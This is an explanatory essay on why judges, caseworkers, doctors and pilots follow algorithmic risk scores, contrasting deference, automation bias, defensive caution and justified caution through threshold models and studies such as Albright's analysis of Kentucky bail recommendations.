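# Deference to risk scores and defensive caution in human decisions

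## Risk scores and two explanations for cautious decisions

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a person is to experience or cause a specified event, such as a new arrest, an overdose or removal from the family home. Judges, police officers, doctors and child-protection caseworkers often see a risk score before they decide. When they choose the more restrictive option after seeing a high score, the two usual explanations are that they believe the score or that they fear blame if they ignore it and harm follows.

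A caseworker on the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, might be about to close a neighbour's vague complaint about a family when the screen shows a risk score of 19 out of 20. The caseworker might then order an investigation instead.

The scene is invented, but the score comes from a real tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. It has two statistical models that use county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child on the report, one model estimates the chance of a placement outside the home and the other estimates the chance of a further call to the hotline. The program turns each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, and the caseworker sees the highest rank that any child gets from either model. A score of 19 therefore means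 that the case ranks near the top, not that there is a 95% chance of abuse. Both models predict events that the agency records rather than abuse itself.

The county's database would contain the same entry under either of two explanations for the caseworker's decision. The caseworker may have reasoned that the models used hundreds of data items that nobody on a hotline has time to read, and that the family was probably in more trouble than the call suggested. Or the caseworker may still have thought the report had no substance, but imagined an inquiry six months later into why someone closed a case with a score of 19.

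A recommendation attaches an action to a risk score, and the same score can carry a different recommendation in another agency, or none. A decision that departs from a recommendation is an override, upward if it is more restrictive and downward if it is more lenient. In Allegheny County, a placement score of 18 or more brings up the label "mandatory screen-in". Closing such a report is a downward override and needs a supervisor's approval, whereas ordering an investigation does not. Caseworkers may therefore comply to avoid having to seek approval, so high compliance is poor evidence that they believe the score. An override is also poor evidence that they distrust it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a caseworker may trust the estimate and still depart from it, because predicted risk is only one of the things that bear on whether to investigate.

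### Why one error is easier to see

A restrictive decision is one to detain a person, investigate a report or refuse a drug. The corresponding lenient decisions are to release the person, close the report or prescribe the drug. *Missed harm* (a false negative) is a lenient decision followed by the harm that a restrictive one is meant to prevent. *Needless restriction* (a false positive) is a restrictive decision in a case where no harm would have followed a lenient one.

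Missed harm is easier to detect than needless restriction. A child arrives in hospital, or police rearrest a released defendant, and the file shows who made the decision and when. Whether a restriction was needless depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. If investigators find nothing, the family may have been safe all along, or the visit may have frightened the parents into taking more care. When a judge detains a harmless defendant, nobody can see that the defendant would have done no harm if released. Families and defendants know what they lost, but they can rarely prove that the restriction was unnecessary.

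Decision-makers are sometimes blamed for restrictive decisions too, such as when a newspaper takes up a wrongful removal or a detainee dies in custody. Still, the usual imbalance in blame gives anyone who wants to avoid it a reason to lean towards restriction, whether or not they use a risk score.

Without a risk score, a caseworker who closed a report could say afterwards that nothing in the call suggested danger. That defence is weaker if the file shows a high score, such as 19, and stronger if it shows a low one, such as 2. A low score might therefore make lenience safer for the caseworker, if caseworkers respond to low scores at all. Responding more to scores at one end of the scale than at the other is called *asymmetric reliance*. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe in *Computer Says No* that staff who decide with algorithmic support usually keep final responsibility for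 the decision but have no say in whether their organisation uses the tool.

### Belief, fear and good reasons for caution

*Deference* means changing one's estimate of the risk because of the score. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of an overdose at 5%, sees a high score and raises the estimate to 15% has deferred. The revision is reasonable if the score reflects pharmacy records that the doctor has not seen. *Automation bias* is excessive deference, in which someone follows a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The doctor would show this bias by refusing the drug without looking at the chart on the next screen, which shows that the prescriptions in those records were another patient's.

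In *defensive caution*, the score does not change the decision-maker's own risk estimate, but they choose the restrictive option to protect themselves, against their own view of what is best for the case. For example, a judge may think a defendant should go home but detain them anyway, because releasing someone labeled "high risk" would look terrible in the newspaper if anything happened.

That last condition separates it from *justified caution*, where the decision-maker restricts because missed harm is much worse than needless restriction. A caseworker who puts the chance of serious abuse at one in thirty may sensibly investigate, since an unnecessary visit does much less harm than overlooking an injury. This caseworker's behavior looks the same as the frightened judge's. A useful test is whether they would make the same choice if nobody could ever trace the decision to them, and a formal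 model can turn that test into predictions.

*Cover* is the protection from blame that comes from following a score or recommendation. It can favour leniency as well as caution. If a police officer follows a low score and offers a complainant no protection, the officer can point to the score if the complainant's partner later attacks her. One person can also have several of these motives at once, which makes decisions harder to explain.

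### Defensive decisions in medicine and public administration

The study of self-protective decisions began with American doctors. In mid-1971, as malpractice claims grew, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare appointed a Commission on Medical Malpractice on the President's directive. An article from that period was titled *The Defensive Practice of Medicine: Myth or Reality*. The MPS Foundation, a research funder linked to a doctors' indemnity organisation, counts at least 1,000 journal articles on defensive medicine and still calls its prevalence, and even its existence, controversial.

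*Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, defines defensive medicine as ordering tests, procedures or visits, or avoiding risky patients or procedures, primarily to reduce exposure to malpractice liability. Doctors may have other motives too, and they need not be conscious of the fear, since a habit that began with concern about lawsuits can become ordinary practice. The Office concluded that most defensive medicine may benefit patients by very slightly reducing the chance of missing a serious condition. This definition is broader than defensive caution, which requires acting against one's own judgement.

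Estimates of how common defensive medicine is depend heavily on whom researchers ask, and how. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a review of 27 studies covering 14,603 doctors, reports rates from 6.7% among Dutch neurosurgeons to 99.8% among Iranian general practitioners. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from a survey by Studdert and colleagues (2005) of 824 Pennsylvania specialists. They worked in high-risk fields and, as *Defensive Medicine in Israel* notes, in a volatile malpractice climate. The Israeli survey covered eight disciplines and found a rate of 60%. Rates also vary between questions in the same survey. Of 211 doctors in *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 59% said they at least sometimes ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests, and 9% said the same of unnecessary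 invasive procedures.

The Office of Technology Assessment distrusted surveys that ask doctors about defensive medicine, because the question can lead doctors to the answer. It instead gave doctors clinical scenarios without mentioning its interest in malpractice, and listed liability as one of five possible reasons for each action. In the most extreme case, a 15-year-old with a minor head injury from a skateboard accident, almost half said they would order a CT scan, 45% of them mainly because of concern about malpractice. Overall, the Office estimated that conscious fear of liability was the main cause of less than 8% of diagnostic procedures. It thought even that estimate was too high, because its expert panels had picked scenarios likely to provoke such fear. Most of the doctors who chose aggressive testing said they believed in it.

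In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) study defensive decisions in public administration. They call a decision defensive when a manager ranks one option as best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another that gives the manager more protection. This differs from avoiding risk, because an investment manager who buys an overpriced asset when everyone else is buying it takes a large risk with the firm's money but little risk of losing their job. A defensive decision can also be a decision not to act. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe officials who hold back useful decisions for fear of personal loss.

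The survey invitation went down through six levels of a large German administration, with managers at each level forwarding it to those below. Of the perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 people who received it, 950 took part. The central question was how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that treated failure as something to learn from (a correlation of −0.31), but this result could not establish cause. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) later showed, in a scenario experiment with 315 managers, that low psychological safety (people cannot admit mistakes without punishment) combined with low authentic leadership increases defensive decisions.

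Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer consider 2.5 an underestimate, because people under-report such things and because superiors with something to hide may not have passed on the invitation. But the wording of the question could have pushed the figure up. It opened by telling respondents that decisions of this sort are frequent in organisations, the kind of prompting that worried the Office of Technology Assessment. The examples that managers volunteered also had little to do with blame for a disaster. Some 35% concerned avoiding conflict, such as keeping a damaging senior manager on the team, and 19% concerned giving in to superiors. Civil servants evidently recognise self-protection in their own work, but the survey did not measure how often it motivates a caseworker facing a risk score of 19.

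### Automation bias in the cockpit

Research on excessive trust in machines developed around aircraft whose computers plotted routes, monitored the engines and prompted the crew. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They tested airline pilots in simulated flights and distinguished two kinds of error. In errors of omission, the crew misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and in errors of commission, the crew acts on a wrong prompt.

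In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid, and they knew that it could err and that their gauges never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of 100 events, and its users missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without an aid. On six occasions it gave a wrong instruction, and users followed 3.92 of these although the gauges contradicted them. People follow the machine because doing so is mostly a good policy. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it.

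In the best-known result, virtually all the pilots in a simulator test shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their stated beliefs about the warning did not match their actions, so asking people whether they trust a score cannot establish why they follow it.

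Skitka then presented the machine's advice and the gauge readings side by side on paper, with the reliability of each stated, and the preference for the machine disappeared. She concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and discounted them. In a scenario about an overheating nuclear reactor, participants still favoured shutting it down regardless of which source recommended this, and more strongly when carrying on might release radioactivity. They had no special faith in the computer and no career to protect, so neither of the two usual explanations fits, and the stakes alone can be enough to make people cautious.

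The term "automation bias" is now used well beyond aviation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 Georgetown University report, connects the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that risk scores differ from cockpit warnings. A pilot can in principle find out whether an engine is on fire, but nobody can be certain whether a child will come to harm next year. Evidence that a particular score is wrong is therefore usually missing when the decision is made, which makes automation bias hard to prove.

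### What depends on the diagnosis

Training and better displays address misplaced trust, and some of them work. In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, those who learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, printing "Verify" beside each one, or adding a second crew member made no reliable difference. No form of training reduced how many unprompted events students missed.

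None of this would help much if a caseworker already thinks the 19 is wrong. That caseworker is concerned with what happens after a bad outcome: who is liable, whether a supervisor shares the responsibility, and whether reviewers judge the decision by what was known at the time. Artinger and colleagues therefore advise organisations to reward a good process over a good result. Experiments on liability can test whether such changes alter decisions, though no change is needed if the caution is justified.

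A remedy for deference to risk scores may worsen defensive caution. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although the experimenters' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect. An agency that drew only on the aviation research might hold its caseworkers more strictly to account. If caseworkers are opening investigations out of fear, stricter accountability would lead them to open more.

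Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses misplaced trust in high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to keep in mind that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Under the same paragraph, in the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The paragraph does not mention fear of blame, which could keep a caseworker from overriding a score even when the system allows it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the provision's focus on providers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of automation bias.

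The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement and migration. For systems that fall under EU product-safety law, the starting date is 2 August 2028. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

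## What each explanation predicts

Decision-makers restrict when they think harm is likely enough to justify it. Deference to a risk score changes their estimate of that likelihood, while fear of blame changes the threshold it has to reach. Simple arithmetic shows where the two explanations predict different decisions, but they often predict the same one, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### The threshold for restriction

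Let p be the decision-maker's estimate of the chance that harm will follow a lenient decision. Let c_FN be the cost of missed harm and c_FP the cost of needless restriction. Lenience has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Restriction is a mistake only if no harm would have followed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Restriction is the cheaper choice when p exceeds the threshold

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

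Suppose a caseworker thinks missed harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation. The losses are then 4 and 1, and the threshold for investigating is a 0.20 chance of harm. If the caseworker puts the chance of harm to a child at 0.15, closing the report has an expected loss of 0.60 and investigating has one of 0.85, so the caseworker should close it.

Medicine has used rules of this kind for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds, because a doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test first. A caseworker who can call the child's school before deciding has a similar middle option, which the simple rule leaves out.

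Now the screen shows a high score of 0.35, as a probability rather than a rank. A caseworker who defers might weight the score and their own estimate equally. Their estimate then rises to 0.25, which is above 0.20, so they investigate.

A caseworker who thinks the score adds nothing still puts the risk at 0.15, but may expect personal blame for closing a high-scoring report if harm follows. If this blame adds a private loss of b = 5, the caseworker's loss from missed harm rises from 4 to 9 and the threshold falls to 1/10, so the caseworker investigates too. Any b above about 1.7 is enough to bring the threshold below 0.15.

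Together, the two motives can also lead to an investigation that neither would cause alone. Suppose a caseworker puts a family's risk at 0.02 and investigates only above a threshold of 0.20. Deference alone raises the estimate to 0.185, which is still below the threshold. If fear of blame is the only motive, the threshold falls to 0.10, but the estimate stays at 0.02. With both motives, the estimate of 0.185 exceeds the threshold of 0.10, and the caseworker investigates. Removing either motive would have reversed the decision, so it makes no sense to ask what share of it was due to fear.

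### Low scores and cover

Low scores seem to offer a better test. Suppose a caseworker puts the risk at 0.25, above the ordinary threshold of 0.20 for investigating, but the score is only 0.05. A caseworker who defers to the score lowers the estimate to 0.15 and closes the report. One influenced only by fear of blame keeps the estimate at 0.25 and investigates.

That contrast weakens if a low score protects the decision-maker from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) includes this protection in a model of bail decisions. Judges in the model worry only about blame for visible mistakes, which are always lenient ones. When the recommendation is lenient, whoever designed it takes part of the judge's blame for such a mistake.

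The effect of a low score depends on how it changes the blame a caseworker expects. Suppose a caseworker expects blame of 5 for any missed harm, whatever the score. The threshold is 0.10, so the caseworker investigates a case at 0.15. If a low score removes the blame, the threshold returns to 0.20 and the caseworker closes the report. At 0.25, the caseworker thinks an investigation is right on the merits, so removing blame for lenience is not enough to make them close the report. They would close it only if they also faced a penalty for investigating needlessly despite a low score, such as a critical audit. A penalty of 1 would raise the cost of needless restriction to 2 and the threshold to 2/6, or 0.33.

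There is some direct evidence that blame depends on the machine's output. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the plaintiff when the account did not mention AI. That share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it, so contradicting the AI raised the share by roughly three times as much as agreeing with it lowered it. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors were told how often its negative results were wrong, the share fell further, from half to a third.

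Officials face the same reaction outside the laboratory. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who drew calls for removal after a man released on low bail later killed. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what happens when a recommendation changes how bad a mistake would be as well as the estimate of the risk. In their model, a designer decides when the tool will recommend restriction and when lenience. The decision-maker sees the recommendation and also has private information, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. The tool draws on patterns in a large database that the decision-maker cannot see.

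The model assumes that the designer and the decision-maker attach the same costs to missed harm and needless restriction, and that the decision-maker correctly understands what a recommendation implies about the risk. They differ only in that the decision-maker suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against the recommendation. After a restrictive recommendation this penalty is b, as in the worked example. After a lenient one it is a separate penalty, g, for needless restriction. The thresholds are therefore:

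- after a restrictive recommendation, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + b);
- after a lenient recommendation, (c_FP + g) / (c_FP + g + c_FN).

Larger penalties make people follow recommendations more often and make worse decisions on average, because they give less weight to their private information. If the penalties are very large, people depart from a recommendation only when they are sure of the outcome. They can then make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one, particularly when the tool has little information and the decision-maker has a lot. This could not happen without the penalties, since extra information that people interpret correctly cannot make their decisions worse on average.

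McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion produces the same behaviour without penalties from an employer or a court, if people treat the recommended action as their reference point and feel losses relative to it more keenly than gains. With costs of 1 and 4, someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains behaves exactly as if b were 5 and g were 1.25. They would investigate the case at 0.15 even if nobody could trace the decision to them. Over-responding to recommendations therefore doesn't prove defensive caution, although real institutions probably do make b larger than g. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

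The model's remedies change the tool rather than the person using it. A designer who knows that people are afraid to go against restrictive recommendations should have the tool issue fewer of them, at least when the penalties are small. Decision-makers partly offset this by taking the rarer warnings more seriously, since a rarer warning implies a higher risk. The designer can also let the tool answer "don't know". If that answer carries no penalty, there is always a way to use it that does at least as well as the human alone or the machine alone, whichever is better.

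A tool that shows a full risk score can have the same problem, because people may read a high number as a recommendation to restrict. McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding scores near the middle of the range, and one of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows why this can help. The tool and the judge each have a signal between 0 and 1, and the true chance of harm is the average of the two. Both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, so the judge should detain only if the chance of harm is above 0.50. If the tool's signal is 0.55 and the judge's is 0.20, the chance of harm is 0.375 and the judge should release. But if a tool signal above 0.50 adds a penalty of 2 for missed harm, the judge's threshold drops to 0.25 and the judge detains, which adds an avoidable 0.25 to the expected loss.

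Now suppose the tool shows nothing when its signal lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The judge then assumes a signal of 0.50, estimates the chance of harm at 0.35, expects no penalty and releases. The missing information will sometimes cause a mistake. If the judge's signal is 0.48, for instance, the true chance of harm is 0.515 and the judge wrongly releases. The expected loss from that mistake is only 0.03, because the case was close. Withholding scores could not help someone who felt no penalty.

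This prediction depends on a blank screen being neutral. If an inquiry could recover the hidden number afterwards, a nervous judge might treat every blank as a possible high score. The prediction also depends on judges and the designer weighing errors the same way. If judges are stricter than the designer wants, pressure to follow lenient recommendations may improve decisions by the designer's standards.

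### Other causes of asymmetric reliance

Pure deference can produce a stronger response to high scores than to low ones, as can fear of blame, since the usual imbalance in blame favours restriction. Suppose a caseworker puts a case at 0.50 and then sees a score of 0.05. With equal weights the estimate falls to 0.275, and the caseworker still investigates. The low score moved the estimate by 0.225, more than twice as far as the rise from 0.15 to 0.25 that changed the earlier decision. But a researcher who saw only the decisions would conclude that the caseworker had ignored the low score and obeyed the high one.

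The mix of cases also affects how often high and low scores change decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and caseworkers weight the score and their own initial estimate equally. A score of 0.35 then changes the decision in cases they first put between 0.05 and 0.20, and a score of 0.05 changes it in cases they first put between 0.20 and 0.35. Each band is 0.15 wide. If a hotline has 600 reports in the lower band and 100 in the upper one, high scores can change six times as many decisions as low scores, even though caseworkers give every score the same weight.

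People may also update their beliefs unevenly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans estimated from photographs how likely people were to be over 21. An AI assistant then labelled each person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants changed their estimates very little when the label confirmed a strong opinion and most when it contradicted one. Those who had already put the chance of being over 21 below about 0.31 hardly changed their estimates, on average, after an "Under 21" label.

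The participants earned money for accurate answers and had no reason to fear blame. If caseworkers think most reports are low-risk, the same habit would make them react much more to high scores than to low ones. The labels were cruder than a risk score, but the results somewhat support the arithmetic used here. A rule that moves the estimate a fixed share of the way towards the advice fitted the average answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

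Justified caution can make low scores almost irrelevant. If missed harm is 19 times as bad as needless restriction, the threshold for restricting is a risk of 0.05. When people give equal weight to their own estimate and the score, a score of 0.05 cannot change any restrictive decision, because averaging it with an estimate above 0.05 still gives a result above 0.05. A high score of 0.35 makes every decision restrictive.

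Whether such a low threshold is justified depends on the real costs. To estimate them, Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. If a month's detention is meant to prevent an aggravated assault, the two costs are therefore equal and the threshold is 0.50. Stevenson and Mayson set a higher threshold because they count the harm of jail to everyone detained, including those who would have offended. In studies of one widely used tool, even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so courts would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one expected violent offence.

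On those figures, justified caution cannot account for much detention on grounds of dangerousness. Fear is one alternative explanation, but Stevenson and Mayson suspect another, that the system gives less weight to the welfare of accused people than to that of potential victims. A judge who sincerely weighed their welfare this way would detain readily without feeling defensive.

High scores may be more informative than low ones. Suppose 12% of all cases end in harm, compared with 10% of those with low scores and 40% of those with high scores. A low score then barely changes the estimated risk, and a caseworker who had learned this from experience would be right to take notice only of high scores.

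Formal rules can have the same effect. Allegheny County requires a supervisor to approve the closure of certain high-scoring reports, which makes lenience more burdensome only at the high end of the scale. This burden is certain, whereas blame comes only if harm follows, so even a small burden can have a large effect. In an extension of their model, McLaughlin and Spiess reduce the numerator of the threshold formula by the burden of departing from the recommendation. With costs of 1 and 4, a burden of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.5/5 = 0.10, just as blame of 5 does. If the burden were greater than 1, a caseworker would investigate a family they knew to be safe. A rule can also work in the other direction. Albright explains that in Kentucky only low and moderate scores carried a recommendation, and judges who overrode it had to give a reason. A stronger response to those scores would therefore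 not be surprising.

Private information is harder to rule out. If a caller describes a bruise that appears in no database, the caseworker would be right to ignore a low score. If callers report unrecorded dangers more often than unrecorded signs of safety, caseworkers will override scores upward more often than downward, and some of the upward overrides will look like excessive caution to a researcher who has only the database.

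Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves a general version of this problem. Without further assumptions, a researcher can explain any pattern of decisions by some combination of preferences, accurate beliefs and private information. To test for mistakes, the researcher must assume that certain characteristics, such as a defendant's record of missed court dates, affect the judge's beliefs but not how much the judge minds each kind of mistake. The researcher must also put bounds on what detained defendants would have done if released. New York City assigns judges to defendants almost at random, which helps set these bounds because lenient judges release people much like those whom strict judges detain. Rambachan finds that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court.

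That method can expose mistaken beliefs, but it is hard to apply to blame for contradicting a risk score. Doing so would require assuming that the score affects only what judges believe, which is false if a high score also makes release more dangerous for the judge's career.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A better approach is to change either the information or the blame while keeping the other constant. In some cases the score only repeats what the decision-maker already knows, so deference predicts no effect. A recommendation could still protect the decision-maker from blame, and Albright found that the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among Kentucky defendants who were clearly low-risk without a score. But fear of contradicting a high score should fade as the decision-maker becomes certain that no harm will follow.

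Allegheny County's tool produced wrong scores for a time. Such errors help tell the explanations apart only if the caseworker can spot them. A caseworker showing ordinary deference should then stop following the score, while one with automation bias would keep following it. A caseworker afraid of blame might also follow it, unless the file held enough evidence to convince a later inquiry that overriding it was justified.

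Hiding scores from reviewers doesn't change what the decision-maker knows. If decision-makers are motivated by fear of contradicting the score, restriction should fall after high scores and rise after low scores that they could otherwise have cited to defend leniency. But people may also worry about looking dependent on a machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people classify blurred images with AI advice and told half of them that a researcher would review their use of it on a video call. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, although their pay depended only on being right. Hiding scores could therefore increase reliance on them by removing the worry about looking dependent, while reducing reliance by removing the fear of contradicting them.

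A shift in liability changes b directly. If an agency takes over responsibility for bad outcomes, defensive restriction should fall even where there is no score. Public scrutiny can raise the stakes instead. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Their beliefs about those defendants are unlikely to have followed the electoral calendar. But scrutiny can also change how carefully people look at the evidence, as it may have done for Mosier and colleagues' pilots, so a change in liability does not perfectly isolate the effect of b.

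The table gives the predictions for each motive on its own, except that a decision-maker with justified caution also uses the score as information.

| Situation | Deference | Defensive caution | Justified caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | The risk estimate rises, and restriction increases | The estimate stays the same, but restriction increases | The estimate rises, and even a small rise can lead to restriction |
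| Low score | The estimate falls, and lenience increases if the case was near the threshold | No change, unless the score gives cover | Little change, because few estimates fall below the threshold |
| Obvious case, where the score adds no information | No change | Change is possible until the decision-maker is nearly certain | No change |
| Wrong score | The decision-maker follows it until they notice the error; with automation bias, they continue despite the evidence | The decision-maker may follow a high score they know is wrong, if they could not prove the error later | The decision-maker follows it until they notice the error |
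| Score hidden from reviewers | No change | Less restriction after high scores; more after low scores that had given cover | No change |
| Liability moves from the decision-maker to the agency | No change | Less restriction, with or without a score | No change |

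## Release recommendations in Kentucky bail and US immigration detention

In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release most defendants without money bail. The state had been calculating defendants' risk for years and did not change the calculation, so judges received the same information about risk as before. Albright used the reform to test whether a recommendation can change decisions other than by informing judges about risk.

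Money bail is the restrictive option here, because a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes the case of Keith White. Police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested White in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, and the judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In most Kentucky cases, the judge decides on bail without seeing the defendant. A pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. In 2011 the score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer gave the judge only the risk level, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

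The legislature wanted to reverse a decade of growth in the number of people behind bars. House Bill 463, its new law, recommended lenient bail (release without payment) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The recommendation covered 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the risk score cutoff at 3 points instead of 13.

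### Prediction or liability

Albright compares two theories of how the recommendation affected judges' decisions. One is that recommendations affect only judges' predictions. If so, the new law should have changed nothing, because a recommendation of lenient bail means that the defendant's risk is low or moderate, which judges could already learn from the officer.

Albright uses "liability" to mean damage to a judge's reputation, not lawsuits. If recommendations affect liability, lenient bail should have become more common only for low- and moderate-risk defendants, because judges could now pass some of the blame for a bad release to the legislature.

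### Before and after the law

The data cover more than 130,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Albright left out offences for which the law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because a change in who came to court could have looked like a change in judges' behaviour.

The simpler of the two designs, differences-in-differences, compares the change in lenient bail among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with the change among high-risk defendants, who did not. The high-risk group shows what would have happened without the recommendation, provided that nothing else in the period affected the groups differently. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13,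 and judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before.

One weakness is that a defendant with no criminal record differs in many ways from one with 15 points. Albright therefore also compared cases on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are much more alike. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. That gap can't all be attributed to the recommendation, because the label also changes there from "moderate" to "high", and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from about 40% to 60%.

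Both of those differences existed before the law, when there was no recommendation on either side of the line. The gap was then 6.5 percentage points. The differences-in-discontinuities method subtracts this from the 12.7-point gap after the law, which leaves 6.2 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. Defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail 16% of the time, so the recommendation increased the rate by about 40% for cases near the line.

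The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had previously ignored it, part of the 6.2 percentage points could come from judges considering the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had ignored it, Albright used the cutoff between risk scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient bail at this cutoff was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges who newly considered the level reacted like those who already used it, judges had used it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

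The level was new in the remaining fifth of cases. At the line between moderate and high risk, the label alone could have accounted for at most 6.5/0.80 = 8.1 points. A fifth of this is 1.6, so the recommendation added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40% for marginal cases.

This range understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats 7.9 and 9.9 as exact even though the difference between them was not statistically significant. The tool's scoring changed on 18 March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable decisions from before the law.

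The 50% figure covers defendants far from either line, so the same correction does not work for it. Albright instead examined people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge on the phone would know that such a defendant was low-risk. Yet before the law, judges granted these defendants lenient bail only 66% of the time, and the rate rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards. Deference to the score cannot explain that increase, because the score gave judges no new information.

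The comparison group for these misdemeanour cases was still high-risk defendants facing all kinds of charges. House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long, and any other provision that made judges more lenient with minor offences could have contributed to the result. Albright reviewed the bill and interviewed practitioners to look for such provisions, and identified the change in arrests as the main concern.

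### Was it cover?

Albright has become more cautious about the explanation. In the March 2024 abstract, Albright put the effect for marginal cases at 50% and described the results as consistent with recommendations giving judges "reputational cover". By April 2025, Albright put the effect at 30–40% and gave reduced liability as the explanation. The current abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website mentions neither cover nor liability. In it, Albright writes that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", and that algorithms can work through preferences as well as predictions.

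The new wording fits the evidence better, because changing judges' fear of blame is only one way the law could have affected their decisions. Judges now had to give a reason for setting money bail. Giving one took seconds, but the decisions were hurried, and a small effort may matter to a judge with no strong view. The recommendation also made release the default, so a judge who used to start with a sum of money and ask whether to waive it might now start with release and ask whether there was a reason against it. The recommendation could also have acted as an anchor, with judges starting from it and adjusting too little.

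The duty to consider risk may have mattered too. Albright's estimate of 80% concerns how often judges used the risk level, but the law could also have changed how much weight they gave it. For example, a judge who had always set bail mainly by the charge might have thought harder after the law about whether a first-time shoplifter needed bail at all, even though the judge already expected a "low risk" rating.

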